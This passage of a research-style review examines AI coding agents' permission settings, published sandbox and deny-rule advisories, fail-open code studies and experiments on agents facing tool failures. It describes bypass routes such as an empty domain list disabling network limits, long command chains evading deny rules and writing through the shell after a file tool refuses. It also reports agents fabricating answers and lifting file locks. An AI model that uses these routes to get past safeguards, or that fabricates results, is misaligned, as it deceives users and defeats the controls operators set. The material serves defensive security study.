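| Gemini CLI | Barbaste and colleagues, July 2026 | Asks about tool calls | Approves everything in "YOLO" mode |
| Cursor | Wang and colleagues, April 2026 | Edits files, asks about shell commands | Skips approvals in "Auto-Run" mode |
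| Copilot CLI | Wang and colleagues, April 2026 | Asks the user to trust each folder | Skips approvals in "YOLO" mode |
| Strands Agents | Strands Agents, undated | Runs commands on the host | Uses the host if the developer supplies no sandbox |

The products that fail closed mostly do so when a reviewer breaks or a prompt goes unanswered. In those cases, the harness is already holding an action and can refuse it. When a sandbox fails to start, there is no pending action to refuse, so failing closed means not running the agent at all. Companies probably find that harder to impose on new users, which may explain why Anthropic made exiting optional. OpenClaw shows that a harness can refuse to run for users who asked for a sandbox without affecting those who didn't.

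### Where the documents and the software differ

Documentation describes what a company intended, but the software may behave differently. In March 2026, Anthropic fixed a bug in which some of Claude Code's managed settings, including the default approval mode, did not take effect at startup if the program had a stored copy of them from an earlier session. Even if an administrator had written a correct policy and sent it to every machine, some sessions would still have started in a different mode. Public security advisories describe further failures of this kind.

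Source code is better evidence than documentation because it shows what the program does on code paths that a manual leaves out. It still can't show how a particular machine behaves, since that depends on which packages, policies and containers are present. Barbaste and colleagues had to study Claude Code from a publicly circulating source snapshot because Anthropic does not publish the full source. Wang and colleagues relied on public documents, and one researcher classified most of their material, with spot checks by a second.

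Both kinds of evidence also go out of date quickly. Claude Code went from version 2.1.78 in mid-March to at least 2.1.305 by late November, almost one version number a day. Wang and colleagues described OpenClaw in April as denying actions at the agent level by default, but according to OpenClaw's September page, commands run on the host without prompts. The product may have changed, or the two descriptions may refer to different layers of its permissions. Either way, an operator should check the installed version, ideally with the commands some products offer for displaying the effective policy.

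The Ubuntu problem affects the default configuration of a popular system, which suggests that sandbox failures are not rare in ordinary use. But many affected users will have fixed it by following Anthropic's instructions.

### Permissions that only widen, and the claim about incidents

Wang and colleagues found that most products let an agent's permissions grow during a session but offer no comparable way to shrink them. Permissions grow through saved approvals in Claude Code, a dialog that expands access in Gemini CLI, and session-long permissions in Copilot CLI. The survey lists only Cursor's administrator policies and OpenClaw's configuration as ways to narrow access, although its appendix adds edits to Claude Code's settings. Users of most products can presumably delete a saved rule, but they lack a reason to look for one because no product in the survey showed how far permissions had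 grown over a session.

Some boundaries are fixed, so they cannot widen gradually. Manus, a general-purpose agent, works in an isolated cloud machine with fixed limits, and Codex's sandbox mode stays the same once the user chooses it. However, a user who finds a fixed boundary too tight may start the next session with a much looser one.

The survey also makes the stronger claim that open defaults were the source of every public incident in its material. The only incident it names in support is from July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. Wang and colleagues attribute that incident to an overly broad sandbox configuration in one place, to permissions that had accumulated over time in another, and to an open default in a third. These problems have different remedies. A stricter default would not have helped if someone had later widened the configuration, nor would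 a periodic review of permissions if they had been too broad from the first day.

The "default-open" category also includes Copilot CLI's YOLO mode and Cursor's Auto-Run, which users have to turn on, so any damage an agent causes in those modes comes after the user has changed the default. Even a complete list of incidents would need to be adjusted for how many people used each kind of product, since a popular product with an open default would produce more incidents than an obscure one with the same risk. The claim may be right, but one incident with three explanations is not enough to establish it.

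## Security advisories: settings that granted more than they said

When someone finds that a product grants more access than its settings allow, the public record is usually a security advisory, which names the affected versions, describes the flaw and points to a fix. Most advisories also include a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in an international catalogue, and a severity score from 0 to 10.

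Five flaws made public between late 2025 and May 2026 concern agents' permissions. Four have advisories, and a security firm disclosed the fifth, which was in Claude Code's deny rules. In each case the software kept working, so the operator had little reason to suspect a problem. The causes were an empty value, an absent person, a check that reached its limit, a restriction that a new session did not inherit, and a default setting.

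### An empty list that opened the network

Anthropic publishes the sandbox used in Claude Code as a separate library, sandbox-runtime. An operator can give it a list of the internet domains that commands may contact. Aonan Guan's *allowedDomains* (2025) quotes the library's documentation: "Empty array = no network access." Someone working with customer records might therefore leave the list empty, but in versions before 0.0.16 this removed all network restrictions.

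Guan, a security researcher, traced the flaw to one yes-or-no value that controlled both whether the library used a proxy and whether it restricted the network at all. The proxy is a program that compares each destination with the list of allowed domains, so the library doesn't need it when the list is empty. But an empty list also turned off the network restrictions. An operator who allowed no domains therefore got no protection, even though allowing one domain would have turned on the protection the documentation described.

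Commands that don't use the network run the same way with or without the restriction, so only trying a forbidden connection would have revealed the flaw. When Guan tried this in Claude Code, he could reach outside servers and scan the internal network.

Anthropic's fix separated the two decisions, so any network setting, even an empty list, now turns on the restriction, and the proxy runs only if there are domains to check. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) credits the report to a GitHub user, bendrucker, who raised the problem on 18 November 2025, according to Guan. Guan reported it separately three days later. Anthropic fixed the library on 24 November and Claude Code on 26 November. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* dates the sandbox's general release to 20 October, so the flaw could have affected an operator for more than five weeks. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479*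 (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's severity as low, with a score of 1.8.

### Nobody there to ask

Gemini CLI is Google's coding agent for the terminal. Many projects run it in headless mode through GitHub Actions, a service for automated jobs, for example to review code changes that strangers propose. In interactive use, a folder's configuration files take effect only after someone chooses to trust the folder. Headless mode trusted every folder automatically, though an operator might reasonably have expected it to be at least as restrictive as interactive use.

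OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), which reproduces Google's advisory, explains that malicious settings in an untrusted folder could let an attacker run code on the machine. Novee Security, one of the two firms whose researchers reported the problem, said in a report quoted by The Hacker News (2026) that this happened before the agent's sandbox started, so turning on the sandbox would not have helped.

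The advisory also covers Gemini CLI's "YOLO" mode, which approves tool calls without asking. Some operators combined it with an allowlist so that an unattended agent could run only a few safe commands. But the mode ignored the details of the list, so a rule that allowed only a command for printing text in effect allowed every shell command. Google had recommended a strict allowlist for jobs that sort bug reports from the public, so some of the exposed operators had followed its advice.

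Google fixed both faults in April 2026 with version 0.39.1. Headless mode now requires explicit trust, and YOLO mode respects the allowlist. The advisory has the maximum score of 10.0.

Google warned that the fix could break existing jobs. Jobs that relied on automatic trust would stop loading the project's settings, and some that relied on the ignored allowlist "may fail silently". For instance, a job that labels new bug reports might stop doing so without producing an error. This failure is safer than the original one, but Saltzer and Schroeder argued for refusal on the assumption that people would notice such failures quickly.

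An operator whose job has stopped may also restore the old risk. Google says to set a variable that marks the folder as trusted, but to harden the job first if it handles strangers' contributions. An operator in a hurry could skip the hardening, and the job would run again. The agent would then trust strangers' files because the operator chose to allow it, and the files would be just as dangerous as before.

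### Restrictions that did not carry through

According to SC Media's *Claude Code vulnerable to prompt injection due to subcommand limit*, Claude Code's deny rules stopped working on very long shell commands because, past a fixed limit, the harness asked the user for permission instead of refusing. VPNCentral's *Critical Claude Code flaw could bypass deny rules with long command chains* reported that Anthropic had shipped a fix. Anthropic's *Changelog* for April 2026 lists three fixes for related weaknesses in deny rules, but none of the entries mentions the limit.

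An OpenClaw session can start a child session under a different agent, which has its own settings. An operator who sandboxes the session that reads messages from strangers would expect any session it starts to be sandboxed too. OSV's *CVE-2026-32048* (2026) reports that OpenClaw did not enforce this before version 2026.3.1. A sandboxed session could start a child under an agent whose sandbox was off, and so act outside its own limits. The flaw scored 7.7 for severity.

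Every agent followed its own settings, so an operator who checked each one separately would have found nothing wrong. The excess authority came from the connection between agents. Setups that mixed sandboxed and unsandboxed agents were probably common, because OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default.

Losing an inherited setting doesn't always widen access. In April 2026, Anthropic fixed a bug in which Claude Code agents on a team did not inherit their leader's mode for skipping approval prompts. Those agents asked for more approvals than the user wanted, which was annoying but safe. OpenClaw's bug was dangerous because the child's own settings were looser than its parent's.

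### A server that let anyone in

PraisonAI is an open-source framework for running several agents together. Versions 2.5.6 to 4.6.33 included an old server that let other programs start the agents over a network. According to the maintainers' advisory, quoted by The Hacker News, the server shipped "with authentication disabled by default". Anyone who could reach it could start the operator's configured workflow without a password or token. The flaw scored 7.3, and the remedy is to upgrade to a later version.

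This is a permissive default, since nobody had narrowed the access beforehand. The operator had only an implicit expectation that a server able to set agents to work would check who is calling. Kiteworks' *When AI Agents Ship Insecure by Default* adds that the server listened on all of the machine's network connections by default and that operators got no warning. The server's code included an authentication check, but the check approved every request while authentication was off. Kiteworks sells security products for agents and has an interest in making the problem sound alarming, though these details are specific enough to check in the source code.

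An attacker had limited control because the server ignored the caller's message and ran the workflow the operator had set up. A stranger could make an agent process the same batch of invoices repeatedly at the operator's expense, but could not use this server to give it a new task.

GitHub published the advisory at 13:56 UTC on 11 May 2026. Clark reported in *CVE-2026-44338*, written for the security company Sysdig, that a scanner began probing for the flaw three hours and 44 minutes later. Kiteworks describes roughly 70 requests in 50 seconds and two passes eight minutes apart, the second aimed specifically at agent software.

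A summary of SecurityWeek's *Hackers Targeted PraisonAI Vulnerability Hours After Disclosure* describes this activity as reconnaissance rather than active exploitation. The activity shows that somebody was looking for exposed servers, but not that anyone misused an agent. Misuse could have gone unnoticed, because the application's logs did not record when a request lacked authentication.

### Why similar failures scored 1.8 and 10.0

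In both the sandbox-runtime and Gemini CLI flaws, an ordinary condition removed a restriction, and the agent continued with more access. Yet the sandbox-runtime flaw received a severity score of 1.8 and the Gemini CLI flaw a 10.0. Tenable's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) lists three scores between 1.8 and 10 for the sandbox-runtime flaw alone.

The scores come from CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Someone answers a fixed set of questions about a flaw, and a formula turns the answers into a number. The questions cover where the attacker must be, what privileges they need and how badly the flaw could damage secrecy, integrity (whether data stays correct) and availability (whether the system keeps working). The published answers explain most of the differences:

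| Flaw | Source | CVSS version | Attacker's position | Privileges needed | Assumed damage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sandbox-runtime | Tenable | 4.0 | On the machine | High | Slight loss of secrecy | 1.8 |
| sandbox-runtime | GitLab | 3.1 | On the machine | High | Slight loss of secrecy | 2.3 |
| sandbox-runtime | Tenable | 2 | Across a network | None | Partial damage to all three | 7.5 |
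| sandbox-runtime | Tenable | 3.0 | Across a network | None | Serious damage to integrity and availability, none to secrecy | 10.0 |
| OpenClaw | OSV | 4.0 | Across a network | Low | Serious damage to all three | 7.7 |
| Gemini CLI | OSV | 3.1 | Across a network | None | Serious damage to all three | 10.0 |

The scores vary mainly because the scorers made different assumptions about the attacker and the damage, rather than because they used different versions of CVSS. The OpenClaw score and the lowest sandbox-runtime score both use version 4.0, and both are for flaws that let code get past a sandbox's limits.

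Small changes in these assumptions have a large effect because CVSS multiplies several of them. In version 3.1, if the damage stays within the flawed component, the score is

*impact* + 8.22 × *position* × *complexity* × *privileges* × *user action*

with a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place. The privileges factor is 0.27 if the attacker needs high privileges and 0.85 if they need none, so that answer alone can triple the second term.

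GitLab rated the sandbox-runtime flaw 2.3 for severity, but the same flaw scores higher under different assumptions. If the attacker can act across a network, the score rises to 2.7, and if they also need no privileges, it rises to 5.3. Rating the loss of secrecy as serious instead of slight brings it to 7.5. If the damage also spreads beyond the flawed component, the score is 8.6.

The low scores make some sense for a library considered on its own, because an attacker must already have code running inside the sandbox. But an agent often runs code that outsiders have influenced. Text in a web page or bug report can trick the model into following an attacker's instructions (prompt injection), so the attacker needs no account on the machine. Guan objected that a score of 1.8 understated the risk to people who relied on the documented guarantee. He was probably right in the case of an agent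 that reads untrusted text while holding valuable secrets.

Tenable's score of 10.0 is not convincing either. It includes no loss of confidentiality, although leaking private data is the most obvious danger of an unexpectedly open network. It also doesn't reflect that an attacker must first trick the agent, or that only operators with no allowed domains were exposed. A score between 5 and 8 seems more reasonable for most operators who had chosen the empty list.

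The base score does not account for how many people use a setting, whether the documentation described something stricter, or how long the failure could go unnoticed. A company that fixes its highest-scoring flaws first could leave a flaw scored 1.8 unfixed for months, even if it had chosen the empty list to protect its most sensitive project. For that company, the difference between the policy it requested and the policy in effect is a better guide to what to fix first than the score.

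### When the behaviour is intended

The sandbox-runtime flaw was clearly a vulnerability because the software did the opposite of its documented behavior. Software that behaves as its makers intended is harder to classify. Google's advisory describes automatic trust as the way earlier versions worked, calls it "potentially risky" and presents the fix as hardening, although the advisory has the highest possible severity score.

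The security firm LayerX found that any extension installed in Cursor could read the login tokens and keys that Cursor stored on the machine, and rated the problem 8.2. Cursor disputed the report. According to The Hacker News, it answered that this access was limited to machines where the user had already installed the extension and granted it permissions. Cursor had not changed the design when the article appeared. Its answer is partly fair, since programs on a personal computer can often read one another's files, but a person who installs a colour theme probably doesn't expect it to be able to take over their account.

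It is also unclear whether Claude Code's deny rules count as a security control. Rowan (2026) writes in *The Receipt Was Lying*, published on a personal site, that a March report of another deny-rule failure was closed as "Informative", a label that bug-reporting programmes use for reports that need no security fix. Anthropic tells users not to treat a rule for shell commands as a security boundary, which would support that decision. But in April, Anthropic labelled an improvement to the same kind of rule "Security" in its changelog, so an operator could fairly conclude that deny rules are a security control.

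Vendors can also document a loss of protection as intended behaviour. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that tool calls by mods, the plugins described earlier, no longer raise a permission prompt, even if the user has written an ask rule. Deny rules still apply. Users who relied on ask rules for those calls have lost a safeguard, but the change is unlikely to get a CVE number because the release notes describe it.

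Documentation matters when deciding who is at fault, but it matters less for security, because an operator who hasn't read the relevant line still has an agent with more authority than they intended. When Anthropic fixed the "silent sandbox disable" in March, it kept the fallback and treated the lack of a warning as the flaw. That distinction is useful because a company may have good reasons to allow a fallback but rarely to hide it.

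### Who hears about a repair

Guan also criticised how Anthropic announced the sandbox-runtime fix. The company issued a CVE for the library but not for Claude Code, and the Claude Code release note mentioned only a fix to "proxy DNS resolution". When Guan asked for a separate CVE, Anthropic refused, saying that "the root cause is in the library". The Register's *Even Claude agrees* also reported the refusal.

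Anthropic's reply is a reasonable argument about CVE numbering, because a CVE normally identifies a flaw rather than every product that contains it, but it doesn't explain why Claude Code's users received no notice. SecurityWeek quotes Guan as saying that the CVE covered a library most of them "do not know exists by name". Guan contrasted this with a flaw in React, a library for building web pages. React's maintainers and the company behind Next.js, which is built on React, both published advisories after that flaw. Anthropic has notified Claude Code's users directly about at least one other sandbox flaw. GitLab lists that advisory, which told users that automatic updates had delivered the fix.

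An automatic update protects future sessions, but it doesn't show whether data left a company's network during the previous five weeks. Guan advised affected operators to check their network logs for unexpected connections and replace any credentials the agent could have reached. A company that never heard of the flaw would have had no reason to do either.

The dispute resumed in May 2026 over a later flaw in the same sandbox. Guan said the flaw had received no CVE and wasn't mentioned in the release notes. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its own team had found it first. It had published the fix in the library's public code on 27 March and shipped it in Claude Code on 31 March, three days before Guan's report. Those dates support Anthropic's account of who found the flaw, but they have no bearing on Guan's complaint that users weren't told.

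Google published an advisory for Gemini CLI, but the flaw had no CVE number at first. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* now lists it as CVE-2026-12537. In the days after the advisory, a company that searched only CVE records would have missed a flaw with the maximum severity score.

### Why advisories give no rates

An advisory exists only if someone finds a flaw, reports it and persuades a maintainer or a numbering body to publish it. Each step is easier with some products than with others. In all five cases, researchers could read the relevant source code. Guan found the empty-list flaw while auditing a public repository, and the security firm Adversa found the deny-rule limit after Claude Code's source had leaked. A closed product with the same bugs might have no advisories.

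Release notes list similar failures that a search of advisories could miss. In April 2026, Anthropic fixed a bug that made Claude Code silently ignore a whole settings file if a permission rule had certain names. It fixed another that let commands run outside the sandbox without a prompt, and a third that kept an administrator's allow rules active after they had been removed. Each fix is one line in a changelog with hundreds of entries. A company that discloses such fixes will look less secure than one that makes them without disclosing them.

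The five cases show that each cause can occur in a real product, but not which is most common. To estimate that, we would need to know how many operators used each affected setting and for how long, but an advisory typically gives only the affected versions. Studies of large codebases can at least measure how often developers write checks that fail open.

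## Code studies: how common fail-open handling is

In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring a rate than advisories can. They searched 40 popular open-source agent systems, including Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenClaw and OpenHands, for every place where the program sends a request to a language model and acts on the reply. They found 496 of these *call sites* in 13.4 million lines of code.

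At many call sites, the model's reply determines what the program does next. The model may choose a tool, judge whether an action is safe, or write code that the program then runs. Weng and colleagues found that 48% of model outputs steered the program or ran as code, and that 73% of those took effect without a person seeing them.

### Finding a check that isn't there

Someone who reads code before deciding which checks it needs tends to accept its omissions. Weng and colleagues therefore analyzed the checks each call site needed separately from the checks it had. For each call site, one AI agent described what the call was for, without saying how the code did it. A second agent saw only that description and listed the checks the call would need, which the paper calls its *expected contract*. It had to give an example of a failure that each check would prevent. A third agent saw only the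 code and listed the checks it contained, and a fourth compared the two lists.

Three of the researchers then reviewed the results, making 17,428 judgments. They checked all the results from most steps and a sample from the two largest, and they reviewed the expected contracts without seeing the code. The weakest point is the first agent's description, because that agent read the code and could have passed on its assumptions. The reviewers flagged 48 descriptions for this, but leaving them out changed the share of unmet checks by less than one percentage point. Another team might still have listed fewer necessary checks and so found fewer gaps.

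### Many checks, few complete contracts

At 82% of call sites, the program ran some check both before and after the call. But only 26 of the 492 sites the researchers could score (5.3%) met their full expected contract. The rate was only slightly higher, at 5.8%, for sites whose output steered the program.

The 5.3% sounds worse than it is, because a site fails if even one check is incomplete. Across all sites, the code fully met 37% of the 2,699 expected checks. If a site needs four checks and each has an independent 37% chance of being complete, it will pass only about 2% of the time. The code partly covered another 39% of the expected checks, lacked 15% entirely, and enforced 4% too late or too weakly. The remaining 5% were "conflicting", meaning that the code permitted what the check should forbid.

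Fail-open handling accounted for 146 of the 1,697 gaps. These gaps occurred at 128 call sites, about a quarter of the total, in 30 of the 40 systems. They also made up 57 of the 130 conflicting verdicts (44%), where code did the opposite of what it should.

However, Weng and colleagues use the term more broadly than security engineers usually do. They count any case in which a program should reject an invalid reply but instead substitutes a default or treats the failure as a normal result. One of their examples is JARVIS, a general-purpose assistant that makes no tool call unless the model's reply contains "yes". That default may be a bug, but it gives the agent less authority, so not all of the 146 gaps widen permissions.

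### A policy check that rarely refuses

Gemini CLI contains a clear case of widened permissions. An operator can turn on a check in which a model compares each proposed tool call with a security policy and returns allow, deny or ask the user. The code that handles the reply has six exit paths, and five of them allow the call. It allows the call if the reply is empty or cannot be parsed, or if the request to the model fails. If a tool has no policy, the model checks the call against an empty one.

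The policy check catches its own failures and returns an ordinary "allow", so the failures never reach two later guards that would refuse the call if the check crashed. The browser retries that POODLE exploited hid earlier failures from the server in much the same way.

Suppose an operator turns on this check to stop an agent from sending customer records outside the company, and the model service it relies on goes down for ten minutes. If the agent runs on a different service, it can keep working, and the check will approve every call it makes. A log that records only verdicts will show ten minutes of approvals. The separate rule-based system described in Gemini CLI's *Policy engine* is stricter because in headless mode it refuses any call that a rule would otherwise send to the user for approval.

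The same check can also fail open on some errors and closed on others. STORM, a program that writes encyclopedia-style articles, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No". It therefore approves the topic if the model replies with a lowercase "no" or refuses to answer. But if the request to the model crashes, STORM rejects the topic. A developer who tested the check by disconnecting the model would wrongly conclude that it always fails closed.

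### Few of these gaps led to an attack

Weng and colleagues also examined which gaps could cause harm by looking for a complete *threat chain*, in which an attacker's text or a model's mistake produces a bad value, the value reaches the defect, and the program acts on it without another effective check. They ruled out 83% of the gaps. For the remaining 290, they asked whether adding the missing check would break the chain or at least narrow it.

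| Type of gap | Gaps found | With a threat chain | Repair breaks the chain | Repair narrows the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-open handling | 146 | 23 | 0 | 1 |
| Action run without checking that it was on offer | 138 | 26 | 19 | 4 |
| Check missing on some paths | 101 | 30 | 0 | 23 |
| Authority broader than the call needs | 90 | 15 | 7 | 3 |
| All gaps, including other types | 1,697 | 290 | 48 | 66 |

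By this analysis, repairing any one of the 146 fail-open gaps would not have broken a threat chain, and only one repair would have narrowed one. The likely reason is that an attacker who can steer a model's reply can often get a well-formed harmful reply past a working check. This result is strong evidence against treating fail-open handling as a main cause of attacks on agents. A developer with limited time for security would do better to make sure the program runs only the tools it offered to the model.

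The result is less reassuring for operators who rely on optional safeguards. Weng and colleagues excluded gaps that appear only in a non-default configuration, which would rule out the Gemini CLI policy check because it is off by default. This exclusion makes sense for estimating the danger to a typical user, but a silent fallback is most likely to harm someone who has turned on an extra safeguard. The threat chains also had to start with an attacker's text or a model's mistake, which excludes those that start with a ten-minute outage.

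The gaps in the table's third row, where the program enforces a check on its main path but not on an alternative one, may be closer to the fallbacks that matter for agents. For example, SWE-agent limits the model to one action per reply only when the reply is in one particular format. For 23 of these 101 gaps, the repair would have narrowed a threat chain. The study therefore gives more reason to worry about unchecked alternative paths than about error handlers that approve too much.

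The 114 gaps whose repair would have broken or narrowed a chain came from 60 separate mechanisms, and the researchers got 38 of the mechanisms to cause the predicted harm in tests. In Skyvern, which operates a web browser, the policy code denied a click in every run, but the code that performs clicks never read the decision. Codewhale, a coding agent, ran Python code from model replies without approval or a sandbox, although its documentation called the feature "sandboxed". In one test, the model refused a malicious request but mentioned the marker that introduces code, so Codewhale ran two fragments of the refusal as Python. Small patches stopped the original attack in all 38 cases, but only 23 of them also blocked every other route.

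### What sub-agents receive

Weng and colleagues left out agent frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build agents. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined whether the defaults in three of them (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and in the Model Context Protocol's (MCP) authorization rules would contain an agent whose model an attacker fully controlled. The three frameworks had no built-in limits on what such an agent could do with its tools or pass on to a sub-agent, a second agent that takes over part of a task. MCP had partial limits, because its access tokens work only with the server they were issued for.

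Dantuluri and Sundi tested LangGraph by running it with a script in place of the model. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read the MCP specification. They acknowledge that none of the frameworks claims to be an authorization system.

In a separate simulation, Dantuluri and Sundi built a system in which the main agent passes one broad credential unchanged to its sub-agents and tools. A hijacked sub-agent could then perform all 8,100 actions in the simulated environment. When their program narrowed the credential at each step, the average fell to 1.5. Both results follow directly from the design, since the credential determines which actions a sub-agent can perform. Dantuluri and Sundi describe the first arrangement as common practice but did not measure how often real agents use it. Their company, VotalAI, sells a product that addresses this problem.

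A broad credential of this kind is a permissive default, but it becomes a fallback if the operator restricts the main agent and the restriction doesn't apply to the sub-agent, as happened with OpenClaw's lost sandbox setting. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent could. Sub-agents therefore inherited the parent's limits, but also all of its access, even if they only had to summarise one file.

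In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. By default, these toolkits control which tools an agent has but not which values it may pass to them. An agent with a refund tool can therefore send money to any account whose number has the right format.

Mellafe Zuvic wrote a program to close this gap, and an early version of it failed open. It rejected any payment greater than a maximum, but NaN ("not a number") is never greater than anything, so a payment of NaN passed. The program's own tests caught the bug.

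### What configuration files reveal

Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, collected 10,008 public GitHub repositories and found agent configuration files in 846 of them. Only 31 of the 6,145 agent files (0.5%) declared permissions, compared with 33% of GitHub Actions configuration files.

The 31 cases are too few to support strong conclusions. Madatha calls the figure "indicative" and warns that a few errors by the search program would change it noticeably. The paper also gives the number of matches before manual checking as 19 in one place and 37 in another. Madatha removed six false matches, so only 37 fits the final count of 31.

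Even an exact count would not show how many agents run without limits. People can keep permissions in their own settings, outside the repository, and many of the files that Madatha searched contain instructions for the model in ordinary prose. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, studied the security rules in 481 such files for Claude Code. Only about 4 to 16% of the rules, depending on how strictly Yan defined a match, had a built-in control that could enforce them. For example, no permission rule can enforce "never commit secrets", because permission rules match commands and file paths, not the contents of a commit. The number of declared permissions may therefore be low partly because the settings can't express many of the rules people write.

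*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) looked for overly broad permissions instead of missing ones. Of 2,660 repositories with an agent setup, 67 (2.5%) had settings that approved a very wide range of commands in advance, such as any Python program. The sample favoured projects that advertise or distribute agent tools, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

The study's first count was too high because the team had treated advance approval of `find`, a file-search command that can also start other programs, as permission to run anything. According to Claude Code's documentation, this approval does not cover using `find` to start programs. Correcting the mistake removed 62 findings. A second program, written to check the scanner, had missed the mistake because the team had built the same assumption into both.

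### From the code to the running system

Kapner and colleagues distinguish between what a file declares, the documented meaning of that declaration, and the agent's actual behavior. Their scan could establish only what the file declares, and they consulted the product's documentation for the meaning. Determining the behavior requires running the agent.

Li and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how reliable assessments based on reading alone are. They first assessed agent products from documentation, source code and earlier research, then tested 25 mechanisms where the documentation left it unclear how the product enforced a limit. The tests confirmed 16 assessments, refined 7 and overturned 2. In both overturned cases, they had thought a protection was missing when a weak form of it existed. The tests also showed that when a product's file tool refused to write to a location, the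 agent could make the same change through the shell.

Static studies can establish that fail-open code is common and show which failure would trigger it, but not how often that failure occurs. About a quarter of the call sites in Weng and colleagues' study had a fail-open gap, but the share of agent runs affected also depends on how often model services time out or return unreadable replies. Those call sites also don't include sandboxes that fail to start because a package is missing, since that failure doesn't involve a call to a model.

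## Experiments and usage data: how agents and people respond when something is blocked

Code studies can show that a check fails open, but not whether the agent or the person running it would notice the missing safeguard and stop. If either did so reliably, silent fallbacks would be a small problem. In 2026, several research teams tested agents by deliberately breaking the tools they use, and Anthropic published figures on how people respond to permission prompts.

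### Errors that agents notice

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave six models 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or working with files. In most of the 1,920 trials, one tool call went wrong. Some of these calls returned an explicit error, such as a timeout or a message that the tool was unavailable. Others appeared to succeed but returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20 to 60% or a list missing an item. A separate model, given no information about the fault, then read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

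Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with explicit errors, 58.8% of trials with plausible wrong values, and 26.8% of trials where the call had worked properly. Part of the 58.8% may therefore reflect a general tendency to report problems. The rates for the three types of explicit error were within a percentage point of each other. Agents that noticed a fault but didn't write about it were counted as missing it, so the true rates of noticing could be somewhat higher.

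These trials tested broken data rather than broken permissions, and a missing sandbox is probably harder to notice than a wrong number. An agent can tell that a fuel reading is wrong if it exceeds the size of the tank. But legitimate commands still work without a sandbox, so they don't reveal that it is missing. The only clue would be the success of a command that the sandbox should have blocked. An agent might therefore detect a missing sandbox no more often than it reports problems that don't exist.

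Asking the agent to be careful did not help. Kraishan told two models to check after every call whether the result was what they expected, and their detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kraishan tested one instruction on one family of models, so a better instruction may exist.

### What agents do after a refusal

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) examined agents' final answers to users. They ran four models on 30 tasks with real files and databases. They graded each of 2,100 runs with a fault as correct, fabricated (the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value) or an honest failure. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750.

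When a tool returned partial data, agents fabricated an answer in 38.3% of runs. When the operating system denied them permission to read something, they failed honestly in 78.1% of runs and fabricated an answer in 15.3%. To check that the content of the reply caused this difference, Kaynar and colleagues made the same calls fail at the same points and changed only the reply. Agents then fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data and 16.0% with an explicit denial.

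This is good evidence for refusing openly. A harness that enforces a deny rule by silently leaving files out of a search gives the agent partial data, and the agent may then tell the user that those files don't exist. Returning an error instead avoids most of that risk.

The honest failures depended partly on a test restriction that normally kept agents from changing file permissions. When the researchers lifted it on 24 tasks with locked files, DeepSeek-V4's correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, reached only 4.2%. Kaynar and colleagues count this as successful recovery, which it is if someone locked the file by accident. If an operator locked it on purpose, the agent has removed a safeguard, and "permission denied" looks the same in both cases. More capable agents may therefore be less likely to stop at a refusal when they can get around it.

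The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether reasoning helps. Across three model families, Kraishan found that the reasoning versions noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary versions, though they changed their next action more often. Kaynar and colleagues found that removing written reasoning from their agents raised fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6%. The results could both be right, because Kraishan compared separately trained models, while Kaynar and colleagues compared the same models with and without written reasoning. Neither result suggests that choosing a reasoning model is an adequate safeguard.

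### Warning the agent or deciding for it

An agent may carry on even when it knows about a problem. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) asked agents how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. The catalogue service had faults, such as ignoring one of the conditions but still returning a normal-looking count.

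Their system, SilentGuard, has the harness detect such faults with extra queries. If *A* stands for the earlier conditions, *B* for the last one and *N* for the count that the service returns, a working service must satisfy

*N*(*A* and *B*) + *N*(*A* and not *B*) = *N*(*A*)

Suppose the catalogue has 150 samples from women and the agent asks how many are from women over 50. If the service ignores age, it returns 150 both for women over 50 and for women not over 50. The two counts add up to 300 instead of 150, so the harness can detect that the agent's count is unreliable.

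Dip and colleagues then compared ways of using that knowledge on seven open models:

| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers when there was a fault | Range across models | Correct answers when there was no fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 32–87% | 84.9% |
| Harness warns the agent | 70.1% | 19–87% | 86.3% |
| Harness warns, and the prompt allows "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% | 83.5% |
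| Harness withholds the count (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 0–3.7% | 84.9% |

The agents noticed the warnings but gave the number anyway. Their stated confidence dropped sharply, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Telling the agents that they could decline to answer helped a great deal on average, but some models still gave wrong answers more than half the time.

Newer models did not consistently do better. With a warning alone, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of wrong answers fell from 89.4% to 11.3%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 59.0% to 63.2%. Operators therefore cannot safely assume that a warning that works on one model will work on another.

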